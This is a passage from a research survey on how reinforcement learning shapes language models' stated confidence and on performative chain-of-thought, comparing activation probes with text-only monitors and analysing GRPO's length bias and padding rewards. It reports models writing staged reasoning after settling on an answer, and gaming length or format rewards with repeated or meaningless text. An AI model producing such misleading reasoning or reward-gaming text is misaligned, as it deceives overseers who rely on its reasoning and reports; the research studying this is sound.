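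Their explanation is that reinforcement learning barely changes the probability of confidence values that the model rarely states. Before each update, the model assigns every possible value a probability. Wang and colleagues show that the push on a value's score inside the model (its logit, from which the probability is computed) equals

probability of stating the value × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

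A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly might state 90% confidence 99 times in 100 and 20% confidence once. The expected Brier reward is −0.65 for stating 90% and −0.16 for stating 20%, and the average is about −0.645. The push towards 20% is the probability of stating it times its advantage over the average reward, which is 0.01 × 0.485, or about 0.005. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.5 × 0.245, or about 0.12, which is 25 times as large. The push is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the probability of stating 20%. The same factor keeps a model from recovering once it has almost stopped answering.

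With eight responses sampled per question, a lower confidence value that the model states 1% of the time appears in only about 8% of groups. The other 92% contain no response showing that the lower value would have earned a higher reward.

The penalty for stating confidence only within a narrow range depends on how far that range is from the model's actual chance of being right. If a model never states less than 70%, its expected Brier score on a question it has a 20% chance of answering correctly is at least 0.16 + (0.7 − 0.2)², or 0.41, compared with 0.16 if it states 20%.

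This theory predicts slow learning rather than none, and the final results are better than the training curves suggest. RLCR raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 on average across eight mathematics benchmarks. The gain was large on AIME 2024's competition problems, from 0.82 to 0.94, but negligible on MinervaMath, from 0.61 to 0.62.

Training discarded any group of eight responses that were all right or all wrong, which may explain part of the discrepancy. If the training curves come from the remaining groups, they leave out the easiest and hardest questions, which are the simplest to rank. Either way, the claim that RLCR fails to teach the model to distinguish right answers from wrong is stronger than these results support.

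### Widening the range first

CalibSFT, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It has four steps:

1. The untrained model answers each training question 50 times, and a checker finds the share of right answers, *q*.
2. Each response receives a target confidence halfway between *q* and its own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).
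3. The researchers select equal numbers of responses for each of 100 target values, from nearly 0 to 1.
4. The model learns to state the target confidence on all of these responses, but it learns the reasoning and answers only from the right ones.

If *q* is 0.4, right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones a target of 0.2. The average target still equals the true success rate, since 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. The third step matters for variety because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1.

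The table gives averages over the eight mathematics benchmarks and eight non-mathematics datasets. The last column shows the share of responses that used one of the three most common confidence values.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Top three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before training | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.34 | – |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 68% |
| Mathematics, CalibSFT then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 21% |
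| Other, before training | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.47 | – |
| Other, RLCR | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.31 | 66% |
| Other, CalibSFT then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.18 | 10% |

Average AUROC and ECE also improved with all four other reinforcement learning methods tested. On MinervaMath, where RLCR had barely helped, starting from CalibSFT raised RLCR's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.73. Evidently the model could learn more about its own errors than it had through RLCR alone.

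The extra discrimination lets the model answer more questions within a given error limit. Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to choose a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%, with a statistical guarantee. On mathematics, the RLCR model could then answer 31% of the remaining questions, and the model with CalibSFT could answer 63%. On the other datasets, no threshold for the RLCR model met even a 20% error limit, while the model with CalibSFT could answer 20% of questions within that limit.

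It is less clear that the wider range itself produced these gains. Without the balancing in step 3, three values accounted for 92% of responses, compared with 47% for the balanced version, yet the unbalanced model had a slightly better AUROC (0.82 against 0.80) and Brier score (0.166 against 0.173). Both models were tested before reinforcement learning, the stage where the wider range is supposed to help. CalibSFT also gives the model direct information about its success rate on thousands of questions, and this may matter more than the wider range.

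Starting DCPO from CalibSFT doesn't help everywhere, either. On DROP, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.76 but worsened ECE from 0.02 to 0.14 and the Brier score from 0.13 to 0.17. The model ranked its answers better but stated less accurate probabilities, as in the last row of the first table.

A more direct remedy is to reward variety. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds bonuses for the number of different confidence values and for how evenly the model spreads its responses across them. Alone, these bonuses would reward another surface marker. In the example with easy and hard questions, a model could earn them by stating 90% or 20% at random, but its Brier score would be 0.37, as bad as always stating 90%. The method therefore also rewards coverage, the share of questions a model can answer within a given tolerance for errors. With the bonuses and the coverage reward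 in place, removing the Brier reward had little effect or even helped.

### How GRPO can push confidence to the extremes

A second possible cause is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compared standard GRPO with a version without this division, using models that predict the probability of an uncertain event and the log score as the reward.

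In a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability, a model trained with standard GRPO predicted 99%, the highest available probability, whenever the true probability was above 50%, and 1%, the lowest, whenever it was below. When trained without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the model learned the true probabilities.

They also trained Qwen3-4B on data from a gene-editing experiment to predict whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in others.

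| | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Simulation, no division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Gene data, standard GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Gene data, no division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

Accuracy here means how often the outcome was on the side of 50% that the model predicted, so it doesn't measure how far off the stated probabilities were. PPO and RLOO, which also don't use the division, gave nearly the same results as GRPO without it. The gene-data result for standard GRPO comes from late in training, after its score on validation data had started to fall, so stopping earlier might have done less harm.

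A small example shows why the division matters. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two predictions of 70% and two of 90%. Under the Brier score, 90% earns 0.08 more than 70% if the event happens and 0.32 less if it doesn't. On average, it earns

0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.32 = −0.04

So the honest prediction earns more. But after GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the better prediction always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference was. The average advantage of 90% is now

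0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

Training therefore reinforces the exaggerated prediction. The rare large loss counts no more than the frequent small gain, so the rule rewards extreme confidence much as absolute error does. Bereket and Leskovec used only the log score in their training experiments, but their calculations for the Brier score show a similar bias.

If this happened in confidence training, a model that was more likely right than wrong on nearly every question would state near-certainty on all of them. But in the prediction task all the responses in a group share one outcome, so the example carries over directly only to confidence-training groups whose responses all give the same answer. Such groups were never used to update the model in the RLCR runs of Wang and colleagues, because the procedure discarded groups that were all right or all wrong. The division may have distorted confidence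 in other ways, but this version of the problem can't explain why their model kept its stated confidence high.

### The same reward with a better result

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with the same reward that Damani and colleagues used in RLCR. The model's stated confidence on factual questions was much more informative than the confidence Damani and colleagues obtained.

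During training, the model's mean confidence fell from 87% to 40%, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of its wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

The Brier score shows that the model assigned higher confidence to better answers. It fell from 0.504 to 0.166, whereas always stating 35.8% would have scored 0.230. A blanket reduction in confidence could produce the other figures, but not a Brier score that low.

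Repeated sampling supports the same conclusion. Before training, when the model stated at least 70% confidence, only 24% of its repeated answers to the question were right. After training, 78% were right at that level of confidence, and 10% were right when it stated less than 30%.

Some of the other figures are less consistent. ECE after training ranges from 0.036 to 0.133 across the paper's evaluations. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 after training is 34.9% in a breakdown by confidence band but 3.5% in a summary by dataset.

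Some of the trained model's stated confidences also remained clustered just above the middle of the scale. On 182 of 500 test questions, it stated a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7, although only 38% of its repeated answers to those questions were right. It almost never stated a confidence between 0.3 and 0.5.

### Was the signal already in the model?

Guo and colleagues argue that training taught the model to express a signal it already had, rather than creating this ability. The most direct support is a small classifier they trained to predict errors from the original model's internal activations. It flagged 70% of responses, and 89% of those were wrong, compared with 73% of all responses. The activations therefore carried some information about errors that the model's stated confidence mostly did not convey. The researchers used the classifier as a baseline for a related experiment, in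 which a model marks uncertain steps as it reasons, and did not use it to test where the confidence values came from.

Three other analyses concern what training changed. The first used a "logit lens", which converts activations at intermediate layers into predicted tokens, to track how the model settled on a confidence value. The original model ended up with high confidence for both right and wrong answers, while the late layers of the trained model shifted confidence towards low values for many wrong answers.

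The researchers also compared the geometry of the activations before and after confidence training, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), where 1 means the geometry is identical. CKA stayed close to 1 at every layer. Training the model to mark uncertain steps changed the weights by a similar amount but altered the geometry of the late layers much more. This fits the idea that confidence training mainly changed how the model reads out existing information. But a model that had only learned to state a lower constant confidence might also show little change in geometry, so the result is persuasive only together with the improved separation of right and wrong answers.

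In the last experiment, the researchers replaced activations at single positions in the text. This had almost no effect at the confidence value and a larger effect at random points in the reasoning. The result suggests that the information comes from the reasoning as a whole, but the researchers consider it tentative because each intervention changed only one position.

### What differs between the two studies

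The main difference is in which confidence values the models used, not how many. After training, Llama used low values for likely errors, while Qwen3-8B with RLCR kept mostly to high ones. Llama used seven different values. Qwen3-8B used about sixteen per benchmark, but so unevenly that they were equivalent to about seven equally common ones. A few values are enough if they are well chosen, as the example with 90% and 20% shows.

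Llama didn't start with a much wider range either. Before training, only 7.6% of its wrong answers had a confidence of 0.5 or lower. This result suggests that a concentrated confidence prior doesn't always prevent learning, though it may slow it.

The two papers model that slowdown differently. Guo and colleagues approximate each update by multiplying a response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The odds of stating 20% instead of 90% then grow by the same factor at each step, however rare 20% was. In Wang and colleagues' calculation, the push toward a value is weaker when that value is rare. Both models are simplifications. The first idealizes a GRPO update, and the second gives each confidence value its own adjustable score in each context, whereas a real model shares its weights across values and contexts.

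The difficulty of the questions probably matters more. Llama was right about a third of the time but stated 87% confidence, so lowering its confidence improved its score on most questions. Qwen3-8B was right on about 59% of the mathematics benchmarks before training and 65% after it, so high values were penalized less. When Guo and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2.5-7B, which got only 21% of factual questions right, the model ended up stating mostly low values, with an ECE of 0.039. The repeated values therefore seem to follow the model's accuracy, as the theory of the best constant predicts, rather than a fixed tendency of Qwen models to state high numbers.

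The filter on training groups may also have contributed. By discarding groups in which every answer was wrong, Wang and colleagues removed many of the questions on which low confidence would have earned the most reward. The evidence is mixed, because a model they trained without the filter, using another of their methods, C3RL, ended up giving the same confidence value in 83% of its responses to mathematics questions. But C3RL also uses a different reward and a coarser scale, from 0 to 9. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR on the same mathematics problems, with and without the filter, would isolate the filter's effect.

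## How much of a long chain of thought is deliberation?

A developer can compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, but a chain of thought is harder to test. A right answer doesn't show whether the reasoning before it contributed anything. In performative reasoning, the model may have settled on the answer in the first line and kept writing as if it were still undecided. Detecting this requires finding out what the model would answer partway through.

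### Reading the answer early

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning, using two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Every question had four options, so each method predicted the letter the model would eventually choose.

- An attention probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. It learns which tokens to give the most weight, so it can find the answer wherever the activations carry it.
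- Forced answering interrupts the reasoning, inserts the opening of a final answer, and reads the probability that the model gives each letter.
- A monitor, in this case Gemini-2.5-Flash, sees only the text. It names the letter the model seems to favour, or replies "N/A" if the text gives no clear sign.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the letter of the model's final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all points in the reasoning. A simpler probe that reads one token at a time reached 32%, so a single token is not enough to predict the answer reliably.

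A probe might work out some answers itself instead of reading them from the model. A control probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, but this control is weak because random labels would also keep a probe from learning to work out the answers. Forced answering is better evidence because it needs no trained classifier, and it also predicted the final answers early.

### The performativity rate

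If the probe can predict the answer and the monitor can't, the text has not yet revealed what the activations already contain. Boppana and colleagues informally define performativity as this gap. Their performativity rate measures how differently the two accuracies change as the reasoning goes on. They divide the reasoning into bins of 5% of its length, take the slope of each accuracy curve in each bin, and average the difference:

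performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Accuracy here means agreement with the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the probe stays at 90% throughout while the monitor rises steadily from 40% to 90%, the slopes over the full length of the reasoning are 0 and 0.5, so the rate is 0.5. If both accuracies rise by 50 points together, the rate is 0, as one would expect if the model were working out its answer in the text.

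| | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's probe and monitor improved almost in parallel on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could often predict the answer before the model had written any reasoning. Boppana and colleagues conclude that models' reasoning is more performative on easy questions and more deliberative on hard ones. The contrast is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose rate of performative reasoning fell only by about half.

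A rate near 0 doesn't mean that the text reveals everything, because the rate would also be 0 if the probe led the monitor by a constant 20 points. The monitor also has instructions to treat a review of the options as neutral and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which keeps its accuracy low at the start. Part of the gap therefore comes from models that go through the options before saying which one they favour, as a careful person might do even with a strong first guess.

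### Smaller models and shorter reasoning

The same team repeated the comparison on MMLU-Redux with four smaller models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The probe was more accurate at the start of the reasoning in larger models. In the smallest model, its accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller in the small models, especially early in the reasoning.

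Difficulty may explain this trend as well, since a small model may have to work out what a large one can recall. But the trend isn't smooth. The 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gave similar results, and most of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter model failed, possibly because their training was unstable. DeepSeek-R1's gap was large at first but closed faster than those of the smaller models.

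If the rest of the reasoning adds nothing, stopping early should not reduce accuracy. Boppana and colleagues tested this by ending the reasoning once the probe's confidence passed a threshold. They report using up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. In the settings they describe in most detail, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its performance on both tests while using 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% fewer on GPQA-Diamond.

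The 50% saving is surprising because the reasoning on this test was supposedly genuine. It suggests that even there, much of the text comes after the model could have answered. But an average can hide large differences between questions, and some may have needed all of their reasoning.

### Changing a step to see what depends on it

These methods show when an answer becomes available but not which sentences produced it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured this with a True Thinking Score for each step, where a step is one sentence:

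1. They alter the step by adding a small random amount, from −3 to 3, to its numbers. If it has no numbers, they delete it.
2. They ask for the answer immediately after the step, with and without the alteration, and record how probable the model's original final answer is in each case. The difference is the necessity effect, N.
3. They repeat the comparison after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps as well. This difference is the sufficiency effect, S.

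The score is the average size of the two effects:

True Thinking Score = (|N| + |S|) ÷ 2

The second comparison matters when a model does the same calculation twice. Altering the second calculation may lower the probability of the answer by only 0.02, because the model can still rely on the first. If the first is wrong too, altering the second might lower the probability by 0.40. The step's score would be 0.21, although the first comparison alone would make the step look almost useless.

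Zhao and colleagues applied the score to eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They call steps with very little effect decorative. On MATH, a set of competition problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, scored 0.005 or less, which means the two effects average at most half a percentage point. The share was nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. The low-scoring steps were mostly calculations and were mixed in with steps that mattered.

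The researchers then deleted steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning and asked it for the answer again. The model kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

A step that can be deleted from the finished reasoning without changing the answer may still have helped the model while it was writing. A failed attempt, for example, can lead to the method that works. To see whether a model could write shorter reasoning from the start, Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own solutions with half the steps removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average response length fell from 732 to 488 tokens. This is a reduction of a third, not the 66% claimed in the paper, but it suggests that the model hadn't needed all of the exploration.

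A low score can also occur when the model reads the step carefully. If the model notices that an altered number must be wrong and works out the right one, it will give the same answer as before, so the step will score as decorative.

### When the answer stops changing

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a model's reasoning where its answer becomes fixed. They gave three open models mathematics, logic and science questions, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, and forced an answer. They kept only cases in which the model failed without any reasoning, so the reasoning as a whole clearly mattered.

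Even so, the answer was usually fixed well before the end, often in a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Depending on the test, the largest jump came after 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. The models often went on to hedge and recheck, but the forced answer stayed the same.

The position of the jump depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the test. This seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*, but Boppana and colleagues found the clearest cases of performative reasoning on questions that DeepSeek-R1 could answer almost at once, and Scalena and colleagues excluded such questions.

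They also tested the text on each side of the jump by altering some of its numbers. On competition mathematics, altering 20% of the numbers before the jump left gpt-oss-20b's answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the altered numbers came after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is biased towards higher figures for the later text, because the model could still see all of its original work from before the jump. Altering half the numbers in the supposedly idle later text still changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model was not ignoring that text.

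The text before the jump showed signs of real deliberation. In many runs, gpt-oss-20b became confident in one answer and then changed to another. These runs were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens vs. 306).

Li, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) report an even larger mismatch between text and internal state in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a step-by-step study of nine open models on seven benchmarks. After each step, they used a logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer from the activations, and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. Commitment by this measure matched whether the text had stated the answer on only 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", which they interpret as plausible text that continues after the model has committed.

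The paper's definition of a confabulated step is looser than this interpretation because it requires a mismatch and almost no change in the probability, but not a high probability. About 85% of these steps came from responses in which the internal signal did not lead the text by two or more steps. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the text tended to state the answer before the logit lens detected it. In some confabulated steps, the logit lens may therefore have missed an answer that the text had already stated.

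The study's interventions are more convincing. Replacing the text of steps that met only this definition had almost no effect on accuracy, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. So these steps, at least, contributed little to the answer, regardless of what the logit lens detected.

Li and colleagues also found that models tended to gain more from reasoning on tests where the text and the internal signal agreed less (correlation −0.42). This result depends on a single planning test, ProsQA, without which the correlation is 0.09.

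### Are "aha" moments real?

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "I see now" and appear to change course. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash mark these moments, which include backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then compared how often the moments occurred in high-confidence responses, where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and in all other responses.

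| | High-confidence responses | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, per step | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, per step | 0.053 | 0.096 |

These moments were about twice as common when the model was less certain internally. The published rates and DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 0.038 imply that roughly 15% of its "aha" moments came in high-confidence responses, although the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

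The timing is even less clear. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as likely in the ten steps after the probe's confidence shifted as in stretches without a shift. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the "aha" moments seemed to come before the shifts, and the results changed substantially with the length of the window. The evidence links these moments to uncertain responses but doesn't show that a particular "Wait" reflects a change of mind.

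Zhao and colleagues found that when a model checks its own work, some of the steps have almost no effect on its answer. In one solution, a model calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait", and recalculated it with more decimal places. Every sentence of the recalculation scored below 0.005 for its effect on the answer.

The two findings are compatible, because one concerns how often these moments occur and the other concerns what each one does. A model could write "Wait" more often when it is unsure, yet ignore most of the checks that follow. The word would then be like one of Model A's hedges, a useful sign that the answer is less certain but not part of any deliberation. The studies also used different material, mostly multiple-choice recall in one and mathematics in the other. They do conflict on Boppana and colleagues' stronger claim that these moments are genuine whenever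 they appear.

### Is a decodable answer a settled one?

*Reasoning Theater* gives an example in which a probe could read a model's answer before it was final. DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3. The probe came to predict the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. Stopping the model when the probe reached 80% confidence, the threshold used for GPQA-Diamond, would have produced the wrong answer.

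When a well-calibrated probe predicts the model's final answer with 90% confidence, it should still be wrong about one time in ten. The early prediction is a forecast of that answer, and the model may still have to do the reasoning to reach it.

A probe can also find information that the model isn't yet using to choose its answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared probe results with the answers a model gave when asked directly at different points in an arithmetic calculation. The probes could detect the carry digits at many points, but the direct answer kept changing and usually became reliably correct only near the end. The paper recommends checking whether an early answer persists and whether changing the activations affects it.

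A probe may instead detect what the model is about to write. If a model is about to discuss option B, its activations may point to B whether or not it ends up choosing B. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates this signal from the final answer at the positions where researchers usually report probe results.

Forced answering has a related weakness. As Scalena and colleagues acknowledge, the inserted text pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. Similarly, most people can name the option they currently favour if interrupted, even if they haven't made up their minds.

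### When a check changes nothing

Checking an answer can be worthwhile even after a model has settled on it. Suppose a provisional answer is right 90% of the time, and a check corrects half of the errors without changing any right answers. The check raises accuracy to 95%, yet it leaves the answer unchanged in 95 cases out of 100. A good check on a mostly reliable answer will therefore appear to do nothing in most of the responses a researcher examines.

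Testing whether a model's self-check works requires seeing what happens when the check fails or the answer is wrong. The True Thinking Score does this to some extent, because altering the numbers in a correct check can make it fail. In one example, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then verified the result. When Zhao and colleagues altered the verification so that it no longer worked, the model's confidence in its answer changed by about six trillionths. If the model had relied on the check, its confidence should have fallen, unless it treated the altered numbers as typos.

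The researchers also added errors to the steps before a check but left the check itself correct. They selected cases in which the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer, then shifted its activations on the check in the direction that distinguishes high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. At the best layer, the model recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases, so the check contained what the model needed but had failed to use. Because the researchers selected only failures, the experiment doesn't show how common they are.

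Li and colleagues tested whether additional checking helps by adding "Wait, let me verify each step" to a model's reasoning and letting it continue. Each test used 40 questions. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 10% to 62.5%. Part of this gain may come from questions on which the model had not given a usable answer before, since 10% is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. On PrOntoQA, a logic test where Llama 3.1 8B had usually committed to its answer early, the added sentence lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 65.0%.

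A check may also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Scalena and colleagues mention this as a possible role for the text after the jump. The RLCR results offer some support, since the model's confidence was less well calibrated without its analysis of possible errors.

A chain of thought can mislead the reader whether or not it helps the model. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B over 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 began reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. A reader would think the model was far less certain than the probe suggests. The model could have written "Probably B, but I'll check the others" and made the same comparison.

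### Does longer reasoning mean a harder problem?

A model that deliberates should spend more effort on harder problems, so the length of its chain of thought might be a reasonable measure of care. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this on mazes, where they could calculate difficulty exactly. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, finds the shortest path. They measured a maze's difficulty by the number of operations A\* needs to solve it.

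On new mazes of the kind used in training, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and the length of its reasoning roughly tracked the difficulty of the maze. On mazes built in a different style, length no longer tracked difficulty. The model also solved only five of 100 grids with no obstacles, which are trivial for A\*, and on some of them it wrote until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

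Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data, not how much computation it requires. But empty grids, though easy for the search algorithm, were hard for the model, which failed on 95% of them, and its long reasoning may have reflected that difficulty. The model was also trained only to imitate search records, without natural language or reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to models such as DeepSeek-R1 that are trained with both.

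Research on language models shows a closer connection between length and difficulty. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that reasoning models propose hypotheses more often as MATH problems get harder and their reasoning gets longer. This fits the longer runs in which gpt-oss-20b considered and rejected other answers. However, when *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compared repeated attempts at the same competition problems, accuracy on several of them rose with length up to a point and then fell.

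## What in training leads models to pad or stage their reasoning?

At least three parts of training can produce reasoning that does little to improve the answer: the formula that updates the model, rewards for length or format, and graders that credit text for looking like reasoning. Padding can also appear when training rewards only correct answers.

### How GRPO favours long wrong answers

In its original form, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, then divides the response's contribution to the update by its length:

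weight per token = advantage ÷ number of tokens in the response

Suppose a group has two right answers, each with a reward of 1, and two wrong answers, each with a reward of 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If one right answer and one wrong answer have 100 tokens each, and the other two have 1,000 each, the weights are as follows.

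| Response | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |

The update penalises each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as much as each token of the short one. When the answers are right, dividing by length rewards each token of the short one more. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives the model an incentive to be brief when it is right and long-winded when it is wrong.

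The correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by the same constant for every response and no longer divides by the standard deviation. With a constant of 1,000, every token in either wrong answer would have a weight of −0.0005.

They compared the two versions by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. At first, responses grew longer under both versions as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. The comparison changes both divisions at once, but only the division by length treats long and short responses to the same question differently.

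*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong responses than when it used only right ones, which is separate evidence that the wrong answers matter.

The problem also occurs in implementations of PPO, a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO. PPO's formula does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text block has the same length. Some reports of models "learning to think longer" may therefore partly reflect this bias.

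*λ-GRPO* (2025), which proposes a competing method, argues that Dr. GRPO and similar fixes only partly remove the bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, still recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer but no more accurate.

### When length earns a reward

Some developers have rewarded length on purpose, hoping that models would reason better if they reasoned at greater length. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a reward of 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus the fraction of the length limit that the response used. Under this reward, a model that goes from using a quarter of the limit to three quarters gains 0.5, as much as it would from raising its accuracy by 25 percentage points. Responses grew longer, but accuracy suffered, and more responses hit the limit before reaching an answer.

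The same study also rewarded words associated with deliberation, giving 0.05 points for each use of "however", "but", "wait", "verify" or "alternatively", up to 20 uses. Responses grew longer again, but this time accuracy didn't fall. The cap probably helped, because the model gained nothing by using more than 20 of these words. But stable accuracy doesn't show that the extra words led to any checking.

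A reward can easily reinforce words like "wait" and "aha" because models use them before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found both in responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1-Zero. R1-Zero showed such signs of self-reflection more often than the base model, but responses with them were not necessarily more accurate.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, designed a subtler reward. Right answers earn more if they are short, while wrong answers lose less if they are long, so that a model will keep trying when a problem is hard. For a response of length L and a limit of Lmax, the reward is

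end + ½ × (start − end) × (1 + cos(π × L ÷ Lmax))

In most of the experiments, as responses grew longer, the reward for a right answer fell from 2 to 1 and the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. A response that hit the length limit scored −10. By design, this reward favors short responses when the answer is right and long ones when it is wrong, a preference that GRPO's division by length creates unintentionally.

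This reward also pays for text that does nothing. If a response grows from a quarter of the limit to three quarters, a wrong answer's score rises from about −8.5 to −1.5, while a right answer's falls only from about 1.85 to 1.15. If the extra text has no effect on a model's chance *p* of being right, the expected change is

(1 − p) × 7.07 − p × 0.71

This is positive whenever *p* is below about 91%. The calculation, which is not in the paper, implies that padding is rewarded on every question except those the model almost always gets right, as long as the response stays within the limit.

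Early in training, the reward made response length more stable and improved accuracy. Later, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The repetition was worse when accuracy was low, as the calculation predicts.

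Their remedy was to subtract 0.05 points for every token in a repeated sequence of 40 tokens. A response that copied a 200-token paragraph once would lose 10 points, as much as for the worst possible wrong answer. The penalty worked best when applied mainly to the repeated tokens instead of the whole response, probably because this showed the model what to avoid. It shortened the reasoning and improved benchmark performance.

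Another of their experiments shows why counting "alternatively" is a poor measure of deliberation. When they reduced the reward for a right answer on tokens further from the end, the model used the word more often and abandoned approaches too quickly. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.9%, compared with 57.8% without the reduction.

*NPG-Muse* (2025) uses a narrower rule that subtracts 1 point if a string of at least 20 characters appears five times in a row. Both rules catch copied text, but a model could avoid them by rewording the same point.

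Later studies found padding in other places:

- *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, used a format reward that allowed text after the final answer. Responses quickly grew longer with meaningless trailing text, while the reward stagnated. Requiring the response to end properly stopped this.
- In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), the answer grew rapidly while the reasoning before it stayed about the same length. With a length penalty, both grew at a moderate rate.
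- *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) rewarded the reasoning process as well as the answer. Without a length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable, with no matching gain in correctness. With the penalty, their length stayed stable.

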